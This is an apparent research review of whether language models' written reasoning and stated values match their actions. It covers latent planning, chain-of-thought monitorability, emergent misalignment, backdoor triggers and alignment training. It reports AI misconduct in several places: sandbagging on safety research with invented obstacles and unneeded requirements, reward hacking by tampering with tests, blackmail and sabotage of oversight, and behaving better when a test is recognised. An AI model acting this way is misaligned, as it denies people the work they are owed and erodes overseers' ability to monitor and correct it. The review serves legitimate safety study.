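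When an agent states a problem correctly but takes the wrong action, the mistake isn't always that it did too little. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had agents manage a simulated supply chain for 26 weeks while hidden problems affected their costs. Each week the agent explained its order in writing, so the researchers could check separately whether it had diagnosed a problem and whether it had responded well. For comparison, they calculated what a planner with the same information would do if it updated its beliefs perfectly.

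They found that current agents had the most difficulty taking the costly action that a correctly stated belief called for. Yet two models that scored below a simple ordering rule ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had correctly diagnosed a problem. These models did act on what they had written, but too strongly, since their records suggest that they spent more on preventing shortages than it was worth.

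### Planning traces that describe the wrong maze

Gemma's written calculations were usually right, but the model often failed to use them. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether written steps can improve a plan even when they have nothing to do with the problem.

They used 30 × 30 mazes and a search method called A*. For each cell n that it might visit, A* calculates

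f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It always explores the cell with the lowest total next. The researchers made the program print a line whenever it added a cell to its list or finished with one. A second program could then check every line of such a record, or trace, which is impossible with ordinary reasoning in English.

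Small networks of about 380 million parameters were trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes each. Some networks learned from a correct trace of the search through each maze, followed by a correct route. Others learned from the same mazes and routes, but with each trace swapped for one from a different maze. The table shows how often each network found a valid route in new mazes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
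|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | The same type | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Mazes with long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Mazes with loops | The same type | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Mazes with loops | Cave-like mazes | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, but they usually matched or beat the networks trained on correct traces. Writing a trace, even an invalid one, was important, because a network trained on mazes without loops, with routes but no traces, solved 10.0% of new mazes of that type.

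Irrelevant text may help in the same way as the filler dots that some models write, by giving the network more steps of computation to work on the real maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the trace works like extra text in the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely and need not mean anything to a reader. They did not examine the activations, so this experiment does not directly support either explanation.

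In another experiment, they swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell when the swapped share was small, recovered as it grew, and eventually matched or exceeded the original level. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training data rather than from the meaning of the text.

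The networks trained on correct traces learned to write mostly valid ones. In mazes without loops, 97.7% of their correct routes came after a trace with no errors, even though a trace can run to thousands of tokens. But when a network trained on a smaller set was tested on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training set, only 51.8% of its correct routes came after a valid trace.

Reinforcement learning could also weaken the connection between valid traces and correct routes. When Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded the network trained on mazes with loops for finding correct routes, its success rate on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the network trained on mazes without loops, traces stayed about as valid as before, so this kind of reward doesn't always make traces less valid.

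The swapped traces show that the text before a plan can improve the plan without describing how the network reached it. This weakens the hope that long plans must leave a readable record of the planning. The networks seem to have needed the extra tokens, but a supervisor reading them would have learned about a different maze from the one the network was solving.

The experiment doesn't show that meaning never matters, because Valmeekam and colleagues changed what the networks learned from and did not edit a correct trace while a trained network was using it. The grid-world researchers did make such edits, and gpt-oss-20b usually followed the edited text. Learning what a sentence implies is far more useful for a model trained on human language than for a small network trained only on mazes. Even so, the results were largely similar when Valmeekam and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B, a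 pre-trained language model, on the different kinds of trace. They accept that written steps can have a meaning that people understand, and argue only that the steps don't need one to help.

They also conclude that people should not rely on written reasoning to monitor safety in critical settings, and should instead check the model's decisions independently. That is easy with a maze, because a program can test every step of the route. It is much harder with an agent that has spent a day working in a company's email and files, and its written reasoning may be one of the few clues to why it did something.

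### From mazes to moral limits

These tasks give researchers more control but are less realistic. The main grid-world analysis used one model and one small layout, and none of the experiments tests whether the most capable current models have the same difficulties. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to larger models, but say that this needs research.

The tasks also contain no moral conflict. In the grid world, a value estimates how much the agent prefers one maze position to another. An agent that understood its situation, preferred to cause harm and acted accordingly would have a belief-action gap of zero. A large gap isn't hypocrisy either. Gemma had no apparent motive for pressing the wrong button after working out the right one, which suggests that an agent can break a limit it has just stated without a hidden aim.

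Researchers could study planning and stated reasoning and values together by placing a room that the agent's instructions forbid it to enter on the shortest route to the goal. They would know the best move both with and without the rule. They could then count how often the agent wrote that the room was forbidden but entered it anyway, and edit that sentence to see whether the agent's move changed.

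## Plans found inside the network before they appear in text

The small networks that wrote out a search of one maze and then found a route through another must have done at least some of their planning in their activations, because the search they wrote out was for the wrong maze. Researchers often look for such hidden plans in rhyming couplets, because to end a line well, a writer has to think of the rhyme word early enough to lead up to it.

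In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The network formed a representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the word. When the researchers altered that representation, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe this result as the first causal evidence of planning inside a language model.

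### Two conditions for latent planning

Earlier studies often trained a probe to predict words that a model would write later, and treated success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that anyone can predict a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 many tokens ahead, although counting needs no plan. A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. They therefore say that a network engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept, t, that meets two conditions:

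1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the network to write t at some point after the next token.
2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the network to write earlier words that prepare for t.

A network completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would meet the first condition. But the network would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably does nothing to produce that word, and the second condition fails.

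The conditions apply the test of counterfactual dependence to a representation instead of a written sentence. Write P for the prompt, R for the representation and R* for an altered version of it. Forward planning requires a clear difference

Pr(t | P, R) − Pr(t | P, R*).

Backward planning requires that the words before t also change, and that they suit t better under R than under R*.

### How researchers find a feature and alter it

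A single unit in a network usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't just look up which unit stands for "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen first break the activations down into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They do this with transcoders, which are extra networks trained to imitate the part of each layer that processes each token's activations separately.

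1. The transcoder converts the activations h that enter this part of the layer into a long list of numbers, z = f(W_enc h + b_enc). Training keeps nearly all of these numbers at zero. Each number that isn't zero is an active feature.
2. The transcoder uses the active features to reconstruct what the layer would have produced, h′ = W_dec z + b_dec. The closer h′ comes to the real output, the better the features account for the layer's work.
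3. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words that it makes more likely.
4. They calculate how much each active feature increases the others and the final output. The result is a diagram called a feature circuit.
5. They set a feature to zero, or multiply it, and let the network continue.

Suppose a network has read "Someone who handles financial records is" and gives "an" a probability of 0.8 as the next word. If that probability falls to 0.3 when researchers set the "accountant" feature to zero, the feature was helping to choose a word that comes before "accountant".

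The fifth step provides the strongest evidence. The labels depend on human judgement, and the circuit calculation treats the network's attention as fixed, so it leaves out how the network selected which earlier words to use.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like this one to test five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" correctly more than 80% of the time. This is easy because "a" is much more common than "an", and the two smallest models did so by writing "a" every time. Only the largest model also wrote "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

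In a second task, models continued sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smaller models could work out that one dog remained but didn't use that number to choose the verb before it, so they wrote "there are 1 dog". A Spanish version, in which the noun determines whether the model should write "el" or "la", worked less well. The features in that version represented the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender.

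When the researchers set the planning features to zero, the models wrote "an" correctly less often. When they multiplied the same features by five in cases a model had got wrong, it did much better on "an", even in the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect on "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

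These results could have two less interesting explanations. The "accountant" feature might push the network directly towards "an" because the two words often occur together. But when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only the direct push remained, most of the effect disappeared, so the information seems to pass through intermediate features that promote the right article. Alternatively, the network might treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog".

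The results are good evidence of latent planning, over a distance of about two words.

### How seldom the Qwen models plan further ahead

Writing a rhyming couplet requires a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme.

Its feature circuits show that the network usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that represent the approaching end of a line of verse directed its attention back to the last word of the first line. Features for that word's sound then became active in the second line and led to a rhyme.

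To test for planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features helped cause the final word.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took a line that a model had written while being steered towards a new rhyme, removed the last word, and had the model finish the line under the same steering. They did the same with the original line. If the model had composed the altered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing that line. It did so about equally often with both lines, so the steering had changed the middle of the line without making it suit the new ending.

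In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active in the largest model before it wrote the phrase containing that word, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". When the researchers activated similar features while models continued children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to accommodate the word. The effect depended heavily on how strongly the researchers activated the features. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model, and that models seem to learn it separately for each kind of task.

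Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training does little to encourage planning. If the network wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", training still supplies "an" before the network predicts the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning it does have to, because it learns from text it wrote. If this explanation, which they didn't test, is right, training agents on long tasks could teach them to plan further ahead internally.

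### Where a rhyme sits in the network

Training transcoders takes a great deal of computing. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used methods that need less, so they could compare models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. They asked whether a model prepares its rhyme at the line break, just before it starts the second line.

They first trained probes on the activations at the line break to predict the second rhyme word, which came eight tokens later on average. These probes did far better than similar probes on ordinary text, which predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In all three model families, the signal at the line break was clearer in the largest models.

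Next they used activation patching. They ran a model on two first lines with different rhymes, copied the activations at one position and one layer from the first run into the second, and recorded which rhyme the model produced. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Probe finds rhyme information at the line break | Changing the line break changes the rhyme |
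|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63% of runs |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |

In Gemma's early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line. Around layer 30, changing that word's activations stopped having much effect on the rhyme, and changing the activations at the line break began to affect it. In the Qwen and Llama models, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line throughout. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

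Ma and Rui traced most of Gemma's switch to five attention heads, which carry information between positions. Changing what these five heads carried to the line break redirected the rhyme in 57% of runs, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations there. In a simpler version of the test, changing only the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the main patching test used only five pairs of first lines. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. The difference between the models is clearer, and another kind of intervention produced the same pattern.

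Even in Gemma, the patching test addresses only forward planning. It shows that information at the line break helps to determine the rhyme, but not that Gemma composed the rest of the line to lead up to that rhyme. The results for Qwen and Llama have wider implications, because their activations held information about the rhyme at a position where changing it made almost no difference. Perhaps attention had copied the information there and nothing later used it. A probe that found "this is forbidden" in an agent's activations might likewise be detecting information that has almost no effect on what the agent does.

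### Answers that settle before the reasoning ends

A reasoning model can also reach its answer before stating it. Scalena and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, *Reasoning Theater*, in which probes could identify a model's final choice on multiple-choice questions before the model had mentioned it. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a probe can identify the final answer better than an observer who has read the same text. They found less performative reasoning on harder tasks.

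Scalena and colleagues measured the timing without relying on probes. They cut a chain of thought after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence. If p₀ is the confidence with no reasoning, pₙ the confidence after all of it and pᵢ the confidence after sentence i, the progress made by that sentence is

(pᵢ − p₀) / (pₙ − p₀).

For example, if confidence starts at 0.2, ends at 0.9 and is 0.83 after the tenth sentence, 90% of the increase has happened by then. In 3,119 chains written by gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was usually close to either its starting or its final level.

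The jump marks the commitment point, and its position varied greatly between models. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family affects this position more than task difficulty does. They agree with Boppana and colleagues that less of the reasoning may be redundant on harder problems, because a model spends more of its text choosing between candidates. On a set of competition maths problems, chains in which the model temporarily favoured another answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for other chains.

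The text before the commitment point usually affected the answer. In one test on difficult maths problems, the researchers altered some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and counted how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the commitment point | Altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the early numbers, they removed everything after the commitment point, leaving the model only the damaged text, whereas when they altered the later numbers, it still had the intact reasoning that had led to its answer. The last figure also means that heavy damage to the later text changed more than a quarter of the answers. In the grid world, too, a sentence inserted late could overturn a move the model had already settled on.

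These figures come only from problems on which written reasoning helped. Scalena and colleagues left out every question that a model could answer correctly without it, so the figures don't cover easy questions, where the answer may be available from the start.

An answer that settles early is therefore different from a rhyme planned in advance. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" without writing any preliminary steps, whereas a maths answer typically settled just after a particular sentence, which suggests that the text helped produce it. The first part of a chain of thought is often the most informative for a supervisor. Models frequently express doubt and check their work after the answer has settled, so someone who reads only this later part could wrongly believe that the answer is still undecided.

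### Hard problems with less written reasoning

The argument that long plans have to pass through text depends on how much a network can work out before it writes anything, and that amount is changing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor and that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to make models much harder to monitor.

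Eleven months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Its two main measures are how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how far it can control the form of its written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model.

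Performance without written reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell. A base model is the network after pre-training, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities that the network gave to the N tokens that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

A network that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising those probabilities to 1/4 lowers the perplexity to 4. A network that predicts the last line of a proof well from the earlier lines may be doing more of the mathematics in its layers, but low perplexity doesn't prove this.

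OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its own base models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If perplexity affects reasoning without text, as OpenAI's study suggests, the newest models should be able to do much more of this reasoning than those of 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the trend may be an artefact of the measurements, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little suitable text to test on.

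Cost also gives a company that handles millions of requests a strong reason to choose shorter reasoning. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but needed more computing. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own test of professional work while producing 22% fewer output tokens.

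The 22% figure comes from OpenAI and doesn't separate the model's reasoning from its finished work. Shorter reasoning is also not necessarily less informative. A supervisor would lose very little if a developer removed only the text a model writes after settling on its answer, but the loss would be serious if the removed text was what the model used to reach its decision.

Developers may be able to counter the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its chain of thought C is informative about its output A. The quantity they reward is mutual information,

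I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C),

which is the uncertainty about the output that reading the chain removes. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and all three improved. In other models, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors to predict unsafe replies.

As with Jia and colleagues' measure of sufficiency, a high score doesn't guarantee that the text caused the output. But an accurate announcement of an action may be enough for a supervisor who wants to stop it.

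### Whether Astra's architecture plays a part

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique had improved Astra's performance but would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn's (2026) *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* identifies the reported technique as recurrent depth and describes safety experts' fear that it is a step towards models with opaque reasoning.

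A network with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Running all L layers r times would raise the number of sequential steps from about L to about L × r, so a network with 100 layers that ran them four times would have about 400 steps. It could therefore complete longer plans before it had to write anything, and the intermediate results would never appear as text.

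The two sides largely agree that Astra's reasoning is harder to follow, but they disagree about the cause. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), OpenAI's own safety document for the model reports that its chain of thought is substantially harder for people to monitor than those of earlier models.

Those who blame the architecture can cite OpenAI's later finding that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report "confused". Infobae notes that he gave no details and did not deny that the model used greater depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki said OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

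Pachocki shares some of his critics' concerns. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), which recommended that developers measure and report how easily people can monitor their models. The EU's code of practice now calls for such a report to its AI Office.

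Astra's architecture could plausibly have reduced its visible reasoning, but this is unproven. OpenAI's base models improved greatly during the same period, and OpenAI says a better base model can do more without writing. That improvement could have had the same effect even if the architecture hadn't changed. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could train two networks on the same data, one with the disputed technique and one without, and compare how well each solves problems when it isn't allowed to write out its reasoning.

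### From a moral consideration to a technical plan

None of these experiments traces a moral consideration from its representation in the network into a long technical plan. The plans that researchers have traced inside the network led to the choice of an article, a verb or a rhyme, and the answers that settled early were mostly solutions to problems in maths, logic and science.

Such an experiment would start with a feature that represents the consideration, for example that a server is out of scope. Finding one would not be enough, because the feature might not affect the plan. Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" feature appeared to represent the word whether or not the network was planning to write it. A feature for "forbidden" might likewise become active whenever an agent reads a rule, even if the rule has no effect on its next command. Marks and colleagues describe how injecting features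 for traits such as secrecy changes a model's behavior, but that doesn't show how a particular consideration shapes the steps of a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing a circuit backwards from a general kind of action, such as a refusal, instead of from a single word. Researchers would first have to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to refusing. They would also need suitable models, but few large models have publicly available transcoders, and the Qwen models in this study perform poorly on complicated planning tasks.

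Such an experiment might investigate behavior like Astra's. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* relays an OpenAI report that the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on coding tasks described as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks described as work on AI capabilities. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed Astra adding unnecessary requirements, abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles. In most of those sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, although a brief ethical doubt sometimes signaled the poor work that followed.

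Marcus Williams, who commented on the results, said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. He thought it more likely that the model considered the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. Adding instructions to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits his explanation but doesn't confirm it. If he is right, a moral consideration influenced long technical work and made it worse, mostly without appearing in the text.

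Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions could be used to test this. If researchers could find a representation of the doubt and switch it off, the 10% score should rise towards 16%. The unnecessary requirements and imaginary obstacles should also become rarer, because the doubt would have shaped the plan through them.

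## How training changes the link between what models say and what they do

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects last beyond a single run, unlike those of switching off a representation. Researchers can train a model to act differently and test whether its stated values also change, or train it to explain certain values and test whether its actions change to match.

### Training a model to write insecure code

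In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to code, about one in five of its answers was misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Some of the fine-tuned model's replies to philosophical questions suggested that AI should enslave humans.

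*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from this work. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes caused emergent misalignment, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. Someone who writes vulnerable code for a class is behaving well, unlike someone who slips it to an unsuspecting customer. The network may have learned what sort of assistant writes the replies in its training data, as the persona view would predict.

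Other kinds of bad conduct spread in the same way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport gave misaligned answers to prompts on other subjects 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect without example answers, by using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for being wrong. A reward is just a number and carries much less information than thousands of written replies, so they suspect that the training drew on a representation the network already had.

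These experiments are strong evidence that changing what a model does can change what it says it values. But most of them measure answers in conversation, and a model that talks about enslaving humans hasn't necessarily become more likely to harm anyone when it works as an agent.

### Whether a learned character explains the spread

Wang and colleagues looked for that existing representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that, like a transcoder, breaks activations down into features. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see which ones made it misaligned. The most effective was a feature they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Some of the models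 they trained with reinforcement learning mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their chains of thought.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for these features' likely origin, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

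Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model acquires an evil persona. They argue that bad conduct spreads to situations that resemble the training examples. To test this, they measured how far each new prompt was from those examples before any fine-tuning took place:

distance = 1 − cos(h, c).

Here h is the original model's activations on the new prompt, c is its average activations on the training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

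The form of the examples mattered too. When Mingxuan Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In a model trained on insecure code, they also found an activation direction associated with misalignment. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply replace the Assistant with a villain. It is weaker evidence against persona features, because a network could learn to play a malicious character mainly in situations like those in its training. Mingxuan Li and colleagues point out that models instructed to be evil show no relationship between distance and evil answers. But that instruction applies equally to every prompt, so distance should not matter. The correlation probably also overstates how predictable a single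 answer is, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the best result.

Some of the measured misalignment may have little to do with bad conduct. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that a model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 5.88% of coherent replies, and one trained on scatological preferences did so in 4.52%. Both rates are slightly higher than the 4.01% that an earlier study found after training on insecure code. Odd but harmless training can therefore produce low rates of misalignment, although it is unlikely to explain rates near 30%.

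*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar problem with attempts to reverse the effect. A few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could again push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

### Good answers in conversation and misconduct elsewhere

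A developer who discovers emergent misalignment would probably train the model further on good conversations. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misaligned answers in their tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest example conversations. Their models also did well on the standard questions, but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained a reminder of the insecure code.

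They tested the same thing by mixing the good and bad examples. The reminder was an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, although the questions had nothing to do with code.

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, same questions in code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
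| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The reminder doesn't have to be technical. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, GPT-4o gave a misaligned reply to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip. Betley's team had earlier created such a condition deliberately by training models to write insecure code only after a trigger. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that these models became misaligned only when the trigger was present. Dubiński and colleagues show that a developer can create a trigger by accident while trying to repair a model.

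A model can therefore pass a questionnaire because the questions resemble the conversations in its safety training. Agent tasks look very different from those conversations, so the model's answers are weaker evidence of how it will act as an agent.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this separation in a more realistic setting. They studied a model that had learned to reward hack, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers didn't intend, such as by tampering with the tests that check a program. The model had also become misaligned more broadly. After chat-style safety training, it answered well in conversation but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Wang and colleagues saw part of the same pattern when they trained a model to exploit weaknesses in real coding tasks. Their model deceived users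 and sabotaged oversight more often, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

One proposed fix, which MacDiarmid's team also studied, is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model in the training prompt that the shortcut is allowed. The model still learns the shortcut, but taking it no longer suggests that the assistant is dishonest, much as writing insecure code was innocent when users requested it for educational purposes. Anthropic has used this method when training its released models.

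Inoculation prompting removed misalignment on ordinary questions in tests by Dubiński and colleagues, but prompts that resembled the line added during training could bring it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model learned from text it had written or from examples that included reasoning. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control examples, which had seemed to cause little misalignment, also gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

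Anthropic found that safety training on conversations carried over poorly to agent work in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in a family of tests that includes the blackmail scenario. They concluded that the company's training had mostly failed to cover such conduct, rather than accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that when the company ran a small version of this training on a smaller model, misconduct in the tests fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

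Two further results suggest what was missing. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if some of its good conduct were tied to the Claude character rather than to the whole network. And when the researchers added tool descriptions to the training conversations, misconduct in the agent tests fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the user's request.

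### Teaching a model to recall rules and reason from them

OpenAI tried to make written reasoning do more of the work in December 2024, when it introduced deliberative alignment. The method has four main steps:

1. Researchers show a model a request together with the relevant safety rules. The model writes a chain of thought that applies the rules, then a reply.
2. A second model, which can also see the rules, grades the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
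3. The researchers delete the rules from the requests and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and replies, so that it has to recall the rules from memory.
4. They then use reinforcement learning to reward replies that follow the rules.

A model trained in this way writes out a rule from memory before it acts, but the rule may not affect the action. The fine-tuning examples contain both good reasoning and good replies, and the model could learn to produce each separately.

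In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI applied the method to covert misconduct. The training greatly reduced covert actions in their tests, but the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it recognises the test in 20% of runs before training, its overall rate of misconduct is

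0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.2%.

If training does nothing except raise recognition to 80%, the rate becomes

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%.

Measured misconduct falls by about 70%, yet the model behaves exactly as before whenever it thinks the situation is real. To rule this out, researchers have to compare runs in which the model has the same belief about whether it is being tested.

### Whether reasons carry over better than examples

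Kutasov and colleagues compared training on good conduct alone with training on good conduct and the reasons for it. They generated thousands of scenarios similar to their agent tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't use those means. Its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

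For another version of the data, the researchers added instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values as it declined, then removed them before training. Misconduct fell to about 3%. Increasing the data from about 30 million tokens to about 85 million reduced it to about 1%.

In the most informative dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around someone's oversight for a reasonable purpose, and the assistant gives careful advice. The dataset contained no agent tasks. After training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well in the agent tests as it had after training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. It also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

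This is the reverse of the insecure-code experiment, where training changed a model's actions and its opinions changed as a result. Here, training changed the advice a model gave to other people, and this changed its own actions. The result also shows that the conversational format alone doesn't stop safety training from carrying over to agent tasks, since these training examples were also conversations.

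But it doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. As a last step, a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this step, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the unrevised replies were also advice about dilemmas. Better judgment in the examples may therefore have mattered as much as explicit reasons. The researchers also switched off the model's separate thinking, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in the reply, and the experiments don't show that a chain of thought controlled the later actions.

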